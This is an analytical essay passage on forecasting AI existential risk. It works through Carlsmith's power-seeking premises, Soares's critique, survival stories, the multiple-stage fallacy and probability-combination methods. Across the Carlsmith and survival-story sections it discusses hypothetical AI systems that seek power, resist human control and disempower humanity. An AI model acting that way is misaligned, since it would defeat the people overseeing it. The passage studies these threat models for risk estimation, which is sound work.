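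The best-known estimate built on an AND gate comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers the danger that AI systems will seek power their makers never meant them to have and will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He focuses on what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion (advanced capability). They make and carry out plans (agentic planning). They base those plans on models of the world that are reasonably accurate about what gaining power over humans would achieve (strategic awareness).

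His argument has six premises. The last column of the table multiplies the probabilities down to each row.

| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Chance that it and all the earlier ones hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
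| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them does not assume that the premises are independent. Carlsmith warns, however, that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have already come true.

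He gives premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialised systems could do most of the work without any single system needing planning and strategic awareness. On premise 3, he expects it to be very difficult to build a system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances, because current methods select systems for how they behave and don't give developers direct control over their objectives. He is much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets. On premise 4, he expects smaller accidents to come first and to give companies and regulators strong reasons to act. He also thinks it is far from certain that systems seeking power on a large scale would succeed, since people might contain each failure and then change laws, products and safety standards in response.

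In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. Treating the first two premises, about technology and incentives, as certain and keeping his 2021 figures for the rest gives 9.9%, so a change of mind about those two could account for nearly all of such a rise. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, chose his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He later thought he had rated premise 4 too low and moved to about 4%. Shah's result is close to Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because people who work on the same problem read the same arguments. Carlsmith himself worries that most of the people he discusses the problem with were already concerned about it.

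Carlsmith calls his 5% a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power even if one of his premises were false. For example, somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. His six premises also cover only one pathway to catastrophe, in which power-seeking AI systems take control against human wishes, so the remaining 95% is not the chance of success. If the chance of avoiding all the other pathways were 90% and independent of this one, the chance of success would be 0.949 × 0.90, or about 85%. A complete model would use an AND gate to combine the premises within this pathway and an OR gate to join it to the others, as in the EA Forum's example.

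### Soares's review

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review the report. One of the sharpest reviews was Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which includes Carlsmith's answers. Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought it was far higher.

Soares first used Carlsmith's own structure. An appendix to the report compresses the argument into three premises: that APS systems become feasible, that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe. Soares gave these 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. He thought both totals were too low. The eight-point gap shows that one person can get different answers from two versions of the same argument.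 But it is tiny compared with the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, nearly all of which comes from their inputs, since both use an AND gate.

Much of that disagreement concerns how the world would respond to a warning. Soares thinks an AI capable of doing a trillion dollars' worth of damage would very likely be capable of killing everyone too, so there may never be a large accident to learn from. If there were one, he expects governments would fail to learn from it. He points to the coronavirus pandemic, which cost about ten trillion dollars, yet he did not expect it to end research worldwide that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but replied that much smaller accidents, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had done a lot to hold back nuclear power. He also thought that if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, research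 bans and intense international cooperation would follow.

This dispute affects the number of conditions as well as their probabilities. If AI that causes a trillion dollars of damage would almost always go on to end human control, premises 4 and 5 are nearly one condition. Carlsmith wrote that he had been considering revising premise 5 for this reason. Raising its probability from 40% to 80% and changing nothing else would double his total to about 10%.

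Soares also suspected Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy, which means making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a probability. Carlsmith had tried to guard against bias by restating his premises in positive terms, so that humanity will be fine if APS systems prove infeasible, or if incentives to build them are weak, and so on. Soares answered that this only turns a conjunctive 5% chance of catastrophe into a disjunctive 95% chance of avoiding it. The calculation is the same, so it cannot check the original. He wanted to see a list of things that must all go right. As an example, he suggested that to survive to 2070, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and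 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. He stressed that these were not his own numbers.

Carlsmith's reply was that the argument depends on the claim that humanity needs all three, which is surely not certain. There is some chance of survival if AGI arrives within 20 years, and some chance that a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem. This seems right, and the effect is large. Let r be the chance of survival when at least one of the three is missing. The total is then

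S = 22.5% + 77.5% × r

The chance of survival depends heavily on r, which the list leaves out. It is 22.5% if r is zero, 38% if r is 20%, and 61% if r is 50%.

Carlsmith's model also leaves out the chance of catastrophe when one of his premises is false. If his six premises have a 5% chance of all being true and Soares's three requirements have a 22.5% chance of all being met, more than 70% of the probability belongs to futures that fit neither list. In one of these futures, AGI arrives in fifteen years, alignment is moderately hard, researchers are careless, and a frightening accident then persuades governments to shut the most dangerous systems down. In another, the accident comes too late for a shutdown to help. Both futures count as safe from AI takeover if we use only Carlsmith's list, and as lost if we use only Soares's. Before quoting either total, a forecaster has to decide how to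 divide the futures that fit neither list between success and failure.

Carlsmith thinks arguments have a true degree of conjunctiveness, which a good formulation captures, so the choice of list is not arbitrary. His example of a real conjunction is the prediction that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe has at least two separate stages, because AI has to arrive and everybody has to die as a result, and he regards three as close to the minimum. Soares agrees that some arguments are naturally conjunctive and others disjunctive, but he thinks the case for survival is conjunctive.

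### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might survive. They consider an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They identify four main ways one of the premises could fail and describe the difficulties each would face.

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. The main difficulty is the pace of recent progress and the amount of money and talent behind it. Millions of AIs with roughly human abilities might also be dangerous even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.
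- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful. Governments and companies would have to agree on the danger and then stop racing one another. Serious accidents might bring them to do so.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. Indifference to people would be enough, but it could be hard to maintain if the systems competed with people for resources or resisted their control.
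- **Oversight.** Dangerous systems exist, but people reliably detect and disable them. The safeguards would have to work for thousands of years, during which small risks would accumulate and new abilities would keep appearing.

Cappelen and his co-authors picture these as layers of Swiss cheese, a common image in accident prevention. Any one layer that holds is enough to prevent humanity's destruction, so all four must fail for it to happen, which is again an AND gate. They also multiply conditional probabilities, so each probability after the first has to allow for whatever made the earlier layers fail. The table gives the results for five imaginary forecasters.

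| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The figures in the table are correct, but two in the accompanying text are not. Cappelen and colleagues describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, and they put the resulting chance of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%. The upper figure is correct (0.95⁴), but the lower one should be about 32% (0.75⁴). Multiplying by 0.75 a fifth time gives 24%, which may be how the error arose. They also write that the strong optimist considers the chance of survival 6,561 times higher than the pessimist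 does. That is the ratio between the chances of destruction the two assign, 65.61% for the pessimist and 0.01% for the optimist. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99% and the pessimist's is 34.39%, so the optimist's is only about 2.9 times higher.

The second slip matters because Cappelen and colleagues use the number to show how disagreements grow when people multiply probabilities. This is true for small probabilities. The two forecasters differ by a factor of nine on each story and by a factor of thousands on the chance of destruction, but by less than a factor of three on the chance of survival.

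They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, at least 5%, and that strong optimism is unreasonable. One of their arguments is that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful systems will appear. Anyone who wants to keep the total below 5% must then be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. This is a fair challenge to people who dismiss the risk without saying which safeguard they are relying on, but it doesn't show that 75% confidence is unreasonable. That depends on the difficulties facing each story.

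They also say that starting from survival stories shifts the burden of proof to people who doubt the risk. It may do that in a debate, but their argument has the same structure as Carlsmith's. They note that denying any premise of a similar argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung produces a survival story, and the same is true of Carlsmith's premises. For instance, humanity survives if strong incentives to build the dangerous systems never appear. Two of the imaginary forecasters get 6.25% and 65.6% from identical gates, so the structure barely constrains the size of the risk.

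The number of layers also affects the result. A fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's 6.25% to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their four stories may not be exhaustive and suggest adding an option for others. Listing many safeguards can make catastrophe look unlikely, just as listing many dangers can make it look certain. Each new layer therefore needs the same scrutiny as a new pathway, and it must be able to work after all the earlier layers have failed.

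Each layer must also be enough for the kind of success being estimated. Cappelen and colleagues count loss of autonomy as failure, but not a future where AIs hold political power but leave people largely free in their private lives. An estimate that counts permanent disempowerment as failure would have to exclude such futures from the alignment story. Alignment is also a sufficient layer only if the systems would refuse to help their owners kill everyone, because alignment in the ordinary sense still allows misuse. Their time frame of a few thousand years is another reason not to compare their totals directly with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070. A technical plateau lasting until 2070 is much more plausible than one lasting millennia.

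### A rule for choosing the gate

The cases above suggest a rule. For each condition, ask whether failure could still happen without it, and then whether success could.

| Could failure happen without it? | Could success happen without it? | Where the condition belongs |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Under the AND gate for failure |
| Yes | No | Under the AND gate for success, so that its absence is a pathway |
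| Yes | Yes | Under neither gate; it changes the probabilities |

The two answers can't both be "no" unless the condition is certain to hold, because either success or failure must occur. The rule applies to a whole estimate or to a single pathway. An AI takeover requires that someone build AI systems capable of it, so the existence of such systems belongs under the AND gate for that pathway. For the whole estimate, avoiding an engineered plague that kills everyone is a requirement for success. A competent research culture belongs in the last row because good researchers could still fail and poor ones could succeed by luck.

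"Could" has to mean a probability worth counting, since hardly anything is strictly impossible. If X is the condition and F is failure, the full formula is

P(F) = P(X) × P(F | X) + P(not X) × P(F | not X)

The last factor is the chance of failure without X. Putting X under the AND gate for failure sets this factor to zero, and treating the absence of X as a pathway to failure sets it to one. For a condition in the last row of the table, the forecaster has to estimate it.

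Carlsmith's third premise includes the condition that dangerous systems be at least superficially attractive to deploy. Soares doubts that they need to look very good. He imagines a team that knows its system is unsafe but decides that deploying it is the smaller risk after learning that a foreign government is already using a copy recklessly. He also expects some deployments to be unintentional, a possibility that Carlsmith mentions in a footnote. By the rule, the condition belongs under neither gate, because both failure and success could happen without it. Success could happen most simply because people would usually leave an unattractive system switched off.

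Carlsmith gives his first two premises a 52% chance of both being true, and the third a 60% chance of being false if they are. Multiplying the premises leaves out any catastrophe in those cases. If catastrophe had a 5% chance in them, his total would rise from 5.1% to 6.7%. A 10% chance would raise it to 8.3%. If catastrophe were just as likely when premise 3 was false as when it was true, the total would be 12.8%. Carlsmith told Soares that he doubted the routes he had left out made up anything close to half of the risk. If they did, and all of them involved premise 3 being false, catastrophe would need a chance of about 16% in the cases where it is false. That seems high if those cases are mostly worlds where alignment is easy, as Carlsmith would expect, but not if they are mostly worlds where reckless people deploy systems that look dangerous.

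His second premise, strong incentives, fails the same test because curiosity might be motive enough. The correction here is much smaller, though, because he gives the premise an 80% probability. Even if catastrophe were equally likely without it, the total would rise only to 6.4%. Dropping a required condition with probability q can multiply the estimate by at most 1/q, provided that catastrophe is no likelier without the condition than with it. Whether a condition is necessary is therefore most worth debating when its probability is low.

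## Putting a probability on each pathway

Once the gates are in place, each pathway needs a probability. For AI, every such probability is a judgement, and people's judgements change with the wording of the question. Psychologists have measured several of these wording effects, and some are large enough to turn a low estimate of risk into a high one.

### Asking conditional questions

In the general formula for success, every factor after the first is conditional. For each later pathway, a forecaster estimates how likely it is to have caused failure by the end date, assuming none of the earlier pathways has. For example, a forecaster might first estimate the chance that people use AI to kill on a vast scale by 2100, then consider only the futures in which nobody does and estimate how often AI systems take control in those.

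The answers can go straight into the multiplication, whether or not the pathways are independent. Forecasters also don't have to choose between stand-alone probabilities and first-cause shares. The earlier example had two independent pathways with stand-alone probabilities of 30% and 20%, and first-cause shares of 27% and 17%. In first-cause terms, the first pathway leaves 73% of futures, and the second causes failure in 17 of those 73, or about 23%. Multiplying 0.73 by 0.77 gives 56%, the same as 0.70 × 0.80.

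The order of the questions doesn't affect the true total. Suppose misuse would be enough for failure in 10% of futures, AI takeover in 20%, and both in 5%. At least one would be enough in 25% of futures, so the chance of success is 75%.

| Order | Avoiding the first | Avoiding the second, given that | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, then takeover | 90% | 83.3% | 75% |
| Takeover, then misuse | 80% | 93.75% | 75% |

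In this example, the probability of takeover is 20% overall but 16.7% in a world that has escaped misuse. Multiplying 0.90 by 0.80 ignores that difference and gives a 72% chance of avoiding both.

The order does affect how hard the questions are. The first question has no condition, so it makes sense to use it for a pathway with relatively good evidence. After that, fast pathways should generally come before slow ones. People can imagine a world in 2050 where nobody has released an engineered plague, and ask whether companies and governments are handing too much over to machines. Judging the chance of a plague in 2035 given that people still hold authority in 2100 is much harder, because it requires reasoning backwards from a late event to an early one. The remainder goes last because it covers whatever the other questions missed.

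The condition matters more when it is less likely to hold. Let s be the chance that the world avoids all the earlier pathways, and p the unconditional probability of the pathway being estimated. The conditional probability can't be higher than p ÷ s, and it can't be lower than (p − (1 − s)) ÷ s, or zero if that is negative. If s is 90% and p is 20%, the conditional probability must lie between 11% and 22%, so the unconditional figure is a tolerable substitute. If s is 30%, it could be anything from zero to 67%. Pessimists therefore need to be more careful about the condition than optimists do, because their later questions concern a world that they consider very unlikely.

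The reason for the earlier escapes matters too. If developers noticed each dangerous fault in their systems only after it had done some harm, and then repaired it, that record gives little reason to expect them to prevent the next fault before it does any harm. A record of preventing faults in advance would give more reason. Both histories are consistent with "no failure so far", so a forecaster has to judge which is more likely.

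### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver divided the race into six stages that Trump would have to survive. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes his argument that even if Trump got very far, the party would go to great lengths to stop him. Six stages at 50% each multiply to 1.6%, which is close to Silver's 2%.

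Yudkowsky used this forecast as one of his main examples of the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's account of the three errors behind the fallacy and replies to each.

The most important error is to multiply plain probabilities where the formula needs conditional ones. To judge whether Trump would collect enough delegates between March and June, Silver needed to imagine what he would believe about Trump and the voters after watching Trump win everything up to March. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead pictured Trump as the weak candidate he considered him at the time. Yudkowsky added that even people who know to use conditional probabilities tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than experiencing it.

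An extreme case shows how large this error can be. Suppose a machine that makes light bulbs has a 50% chance of being set up correctly, and that its bulbs all work if it is and all fail if it isn't. Each of ten bulbs has a 50% chance of working, and the chance that all ten work is also 50%, because if one works, they all do. Multiplying the ten probabilities together would instead give about one in a thousand.

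Another error is to treat a stage as necessary when the event could happen without it. The tests for choosing a gate should catch this. Yudkowsky didn't think this error had played much part in Silver's forecast.

The remaining error comes from people's preference for middling probabilities. Someone who is uncomfortable going above 80% for any single step can't give a ten-step event more than 11%, however likely the event is. If the right answer were 90%, ten equally likely steps would each need about 99%, and few people would assign 99% to a judgement about politics. Yudkowsky pointed out that a motivated sceptic will also be tempted to list more steps.

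The name "multiple-stage fallacy" is slightly misleading, since multiplying conditional probabilities is valid for any set of events. If the product is wrong, at least one input is wrong, or the event could also happen without one of the stages. To refute an estimate, a critic therefore has to say which probability is too low or which stage is unnecessary, not just name the fallacy.

Silver later agreed that his numbers had been too low. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion, quotes him as writing that 2% or 5% was a mistake but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. With six equally likely stages, a total of 10% to 15% requires a probability of 68% to 73% for each, instead of 50%. The change to each stage looks small, but it raises the total at least sixfold.

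The structure of the forecast may not have been the main problem. Sam Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, blamed Silver for going beyond the data, which Wang thought had pointed to Trump for a long time, and agreed with Silver's own view that he should have built a real statistical model. A single outcome can't settle whether 2% was unreasonable, because things with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Trump's victory favours a forecaster who said 12% over one who said 2% by six to one, which is fairly strong evidence about those two forecasts but much weaker evidence about forecasting in stages.

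### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) will work. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

Kaufman answered that his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote had explained. For instance, he thought simulating his brain was unlikely to be too expensive, because a civilisation able to scan it would very likely have cheap and powerful computers. He had considered other routes, such as reviving the body itself, but gave that less than 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic. He admitted that his first version had a problem with middling probabilities, because its many "other" categories together gave a 75% chance of failure for reasons he hadn't named. He had since fixed this.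 He also said he wasn't a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and, before doing the calculation, had set a threshold above which he would sign up.

He accepted that it is very hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he still thought the method was good because it makes people think through the steps. Businesses use it to predict how many website visitors will buy something, by estimating the fraction who get past each step. He said these estimates do much better than guessing the final figure directly.

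The comparison with businesses is not much help for AI. A shop can count how many customers reach each page and correct its figures within a week, but nobody can count how many civilisations get past each danger. Kaufman made a stronger point when he said that two bad examples can't show whether a method usually helps or hurts, and he asked readers for more examples.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on LessWrong, argues that multiplying the probabilities of stages does give systematically low answers, more because of weak conditioning than because of missing routes. Its evidence comes from reviewers of Carlsmith's report, who gave their own probabilities for his six premises. In thirteen of the fifteen possible pairs of premises, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability also tended to give the other a higher one. The post suggests that broad beliefs explain this pattern.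 For example, someone who thinks that society rarely resists powerful incentives will expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them carelessly. If the early premises come true against a reviewer's expectations, the broad belief behind the low probabilities is probably wrong, and the reviewer's probabilities for the later premises should rise.

The post compares this to a trader who loses money on three companies on three consecutive days. The trader should hesitate before betting against the market on a fourth company, even without finding a flaw in any of the three analyses. This seems right, and it explains how careful people can still condition too weakly, by revising their view of the events but not their trust in their own judgement. The correlations are poor evidence, as the post concedes. There were few reviewers, and the pattern shows only that some were consistently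 more worried than others, not that the less worried ones were mistaken.

### The same mistake in reverse

A long list of dangers can inflate the estimated risk in the same way. Suppose twenty independent pathways each have a true probability of 2%, and someone assigns each 5%. The estimated chance of failure is then 64%, when the true chance is 33%. Hardly anyone could tell a 2% danger from a 5% danger when neither has ever happened, and 5% may feel like a cautious figure.

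This is the original fallacy with success and failure swapped. Avoiding twenty pathways is a chain of twenty stages, and the forecaster in the example gave each stage 95% when it should have been 98%. Forecasters can also make the same conditioning errors here. A civilisation that had met fourteen of Soares's fifteen requirements would be unusually competent or unusually lucky, and if it was competent, it would find the fifteenth much easier than an ordinary civilisation would. A reader who gives each requirement the odds it would have in today's world will therefore be too pessimistic, for the same reason that Silver underestimated Trump's chances.

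People who argue for high risk seldom do this calculation openly. More often they say the case is disjunctive and leave the audience to form an impression, which is harder to correct because there are no numbers to dispute. When someone does give numbers, inflated estimates are easier to notice if they are first-cause shares, because these are added together and a long list of inflated shares will eventually total more than 100%. The product rule always gives a result between zero and one, however inflated the inputs are.

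### Experiments on wholes and parts

In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between gambles. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes three kinds of event that participants could bet on.

| Event | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Drawing a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
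| Drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

The players put each marble back before the next draw. Most people preferred the 48% bet to the 50% bet, and the 50% bet to the 52% bet. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates of a compound event's probability are biased towards the probabilities of its components, so they overrate the 48% event and underrate the 52% event. Because the bets in each pair differ by only two percentage points, these choices show the direction of the bias but not its size.

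The last bet has the same structure as seven independent pathways, each with a 10% chance of causing failure. Together they give a 52% chance of failure, but most people apparently feel that the chance is less than even. This supports the complaint that people underrate the combined danger of a list of modest risks when they don't calculate it. It is equally a reason not to trust a seven-step story of catastrophe just because every step seems likely.

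Other experiments concern people who judge the parts separately. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed participants a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate how often each branch would be to blame. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants who saw it gave "all other problems" about 8%. Another group saw a version without the starting system, the ignition or vandalism. If they had noticed the three missing branches, their figure for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but they gave it 14%.

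A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, compared experts with laymen and found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested several explanations and attributed the error mainly to availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Causes that nobody mentions don't come to mind, so people give them too little weight.

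The participants with the shortened diagram behaved as if its named branches covered 86% of failures, while the answers to the full diagram imply that they covered only 53%. If the listed pathways to an AI catastrophe add up to 20%, dividing by 0.86 gives a total of 23%, and dividing by 0.53 gives 38%. A list of AI dangers may be more or less complete than a car diagram missing half its named branches, so these figures are only a warning of how wrong a confident judgement of completeness can be. The answers to the full diagram were also only other people's opinions, and naming a branch may itself have made it seem more important.

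*Fault Trees* also reports that people thought a branch accounted for more of the failures when the experimenters split it in two. This bears on double counting and is another reason to keep the variants of a pathway under a single heading. Describing them fully there does little harm, since adding detail to the whole tree or to some branches had only small effects.

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) explained such findings with a general theory that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Unpacking an event, by naming particular ways it could happen, raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowers it. In one study, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. They gave "natural causes" 58% on average, but their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural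 causes added up to 73%. They gave "unnatural causes" 32%, but their estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

The true figures were about 92% for natural causes and 8% for unnatural ones, so unpacking made the first estimate more accurate and the second less accurate. Because unpacking raises estimates whether they started too low or too high, a rise in someone's estimate after reading a list of AI dangers does not by itself show that they have learned something.

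The gap between people's estimate for the whole and the sum of their estimates for its parts was smaller when they estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help to ask "in how many of 1,000 futures?" The theory also holds that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them add up to 100%. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues) reports experiments in which such pairs added up to more than 100% in some cases and less in others. Someone who gives failure a 20% chance may not give success 80% when asked a week later, so it is worth asking about both.

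Experts on world politics are open to the same influence. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how such experts think about ways history might have gone differently. When experts considered one by one the ways the Cuban missile crisis could have turned violent, they gave violence a higher total probability than when they considered it as a whole. The more effort they put into exploring imaginary histories, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them. But experts with strong theories and a liking for settled explanations had the opposite weakness. They tended to dismiss the idea that events had nearly gone another way.

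Both types probably exist among people who argue about AI. Someone who has spent ten years imagining routes to catastrophe may assign each one too high a probability, and someone with a firm theory that societies always adapt to new technology may not take any of them seriously.

### Reconciling the total with the parts

People who judge a disjunction as a whole tend to underrate its probability, because they focus on the small probability of each part or fail to think of some parts. When people instead judge the parts one at a time from a list they are given, the total tends to be too high. An estimate of the chance of success is therefore likely to be too high if it comes from a general impression and too low if it comes from a long list of pathways to failure.

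The best response is to ask for both estimates and have the forecaster reconcile them. The forecaster should give the total before seeing the list, since the list would otherwise influence it. In a group, half the members could give a total before seeing the list and half after, which would show how much the list changes people's estimates. Success needs to be described in as much detail as failure, because describing only one outcome in detail makes it seem more likely. The four survival stories of Cappelen and his co-authors could supply this detail, as long as the forecaster treats them as reminders and not as extra factors to multiply.

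A contradiction between the total and the parts is not always obvious. Kaufman gives the example of someone who puts the chance of war at 50%, the chance of war with Russia at 50%, and the chance of war with China at 50%. Those figures are consistent only if the country would never fight one without fighting the other. Answers to conditional questions determine the total exactly, so any other total contradicts them.

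An imaginary forecaster first gives failure by 2100 a 15% chance, then goes down the list of pathways and estimates the probability of each, assuming the world has avoided the ones above it.

| Pathway | First answer | Scaled down to fit 15% | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to kill on a vast scale | 5% | 2.0% | 3% |
| AI systems take control | 10% | 4.1% | 10% |
| A small group seizes power permanently | 8% | 3.3% | 4% |
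| AI leads to war | 4% | 1.6% | 2% |
| People hand over control | 7% | 2.9% | 3% |
| Remainder | 5% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Chance of failure | 33% | 15% | 23% |

The first answers imply a 33% chance of failure, more than twice the original total. Each answer looks modest by itself, so the forecaster might never have noticed the conflict without multiplying.

The middle column shows what the forecaster would have to believe to keep the 15%. Every pathway's probability shrinks in about the same proportion when each chance of avoidance is raised to the power k, where k = ln(0.85) ÷ ln(0.667), or about 0.40. The forecaster can now ask whether 4% is enough for AI takeover or there are particular reasons for 10%, and whether 8% for a seizure of power was a considered view or just a number that seemed small enough.

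In this example, the forecaster keeps the 10% for takeover because it rests on arguments that the forecaster had not considered when forming a first impression. The other figures are mostly guesses that looked too small to worry about, so the forecaster lowers them and arrives at an overall estimate of 23%. Averaging 15% and 33% would have given nearly the same number, but without showing which beliefs had changed or why. A different forecaster might find good reasons for all six answers and move to 33%, or find none and return to 15%.

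Neither starting point deserves automatic trust, but the gap between them is informative. A forecaster who publishes the 23% should also publish the 15% and the 33%, so that readers can see how much the answer shifted when only the question changed.

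## Combining the probabilities across pathways and over time

The chance of success depends on the probability of catastrophe from each pathway, how often two or more pathways would each be enough to cause a catastrophe in the same future, and how the risk builds up over the years.

In the running example below, an imaginary forecaster gives the stand-alone probability of each pathway by 2100. The numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

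| Pathway | Stand-alone probability |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes control | 20% |
| A small group seizes permanent power | 15% |
| Misuse of AI causes mass death | 10% |
| An AI race leads to catastrophic war | 10% |
| People gradually lose their influence | 5% |

Mass death and war count only if they lead to one of the three endpoints. The forecaster left out the rest to keep the list short.

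### Limits that hold however the pathways are related

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and each gets a mark for every pathway that would be enough to ruin it. Twenty futures get a mark for takeover, 15 for the seizure of power, 10 each for misuse and war, and 5 for gradual loss of influence. That makes 60 marks, and a future fails if it has at least one.

The largest number of futures fail when the pathways are mutually exclusive, so that no two marks fall on the same future. Then 60 futures fail and 40 succeed. No more than 60 can fail, because there are only 60 marks.

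At most 80 futures can succeed, because the 20 that takeover has already marked fail whatever else happens in them. All 80 succeed if the 40 marks from the other four pathways fall on those same 20 futures. The other dangers would then arise only in worlds that misaligned AI would have ruined anyway.

For any list of pathways, the chance of success therefore lies between two limits, which mathematicians call the Fréchet bounds:

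1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ≤ S ≤ 1 − (the largest p)

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. Any value between the limits is possible for some arrangement of the marks.

The same five numbers allow a chance of success anywhere from 40%, where failure is more likely than not, to 80%, where success is four times as likely as failure. Longer lists can leave an even wider range. Fifteen requirements with an 86% chance each, the odds used earlier to illustrate Soares's list, allow a chance of success anywhere from zero to 86%. A long list of separate probabilities hardly limits the overall chance of success without a claim about how the items are related.

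### Conditional inputs and the independent case

Conditional probabilities supply that claim. They go into the chain rule, the general formula for the probability of success. Suppose the forecaster considers the fast pathways first and gives these answers.

| Pathway, in the order of the questions | Stand-alone | Given that the world avoids those above | Successful futures left, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
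| Misuse causes mass death | 10% | 10% | 900 |
| A race leads to catastrophic war | 10% | 9% | 819 |
| Misaligned AI takes control | 20% | 17% | 680 |
| A small group seizes power | 15% | 12% | 598 |
| People gradually lose their influence | 5% | 4% | 574 |

If the forecaster's answers are right, the chance of success is exactly 57.4%. It must also lie within the Fréchet bounds for the stand-alone figures. A result outside those bounds, such as 85%, would show that the forecaster's two sets of answers contradicted each other.

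The number of futures lost at each row does not measure how often that pathway would cause a catastrophe first. If misuse and takeover would each be enough to cause a catastrophe in some future, the table removes that future at the misuse row only because misuse is listed first.

Five conditional answers are enough to calculate the total, but not to describe fully how the pathways are related. Five events that each either happen or don't have 32 possible combinations, and a forecaster would need 31 numbers to fix all their probabilities. Twenty events would require more than a million. The chain rule requires far fewer because it concerns only worlds that have escaped so far. A forecaster who wants to know how likely war is in a world that has suffered mass misuse needs more than the five answers.

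If the pathways are independent, the stand-alone figures can go straight into the product rule:

S = 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 52.3%

This is about five points lower than the chain-rule result. The forecaster's conditional answers are slightly lower than the stand-alone ones, perhaps because shared causes such as good government give a world that has avoided some of the dangers a better than average chance of avoiding the rest.

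### When adding is good enough

Many people add the risks, which counts a future twice if two pathways would each ruin it. For two independent pathways, the sum is too high by p₁p₂, the product of their probabilities. For more independent pathways, the error is less than half the square of the sum, so if the risks add up to 10%, the error is below half a percentage point.

The running example is well outside that range. Its risks add up to 60%, but the product rule gives a 47.7% chance of failure. If every input were a tenth as large, the two methods would nearly agree, giving 6% and 5.9%.

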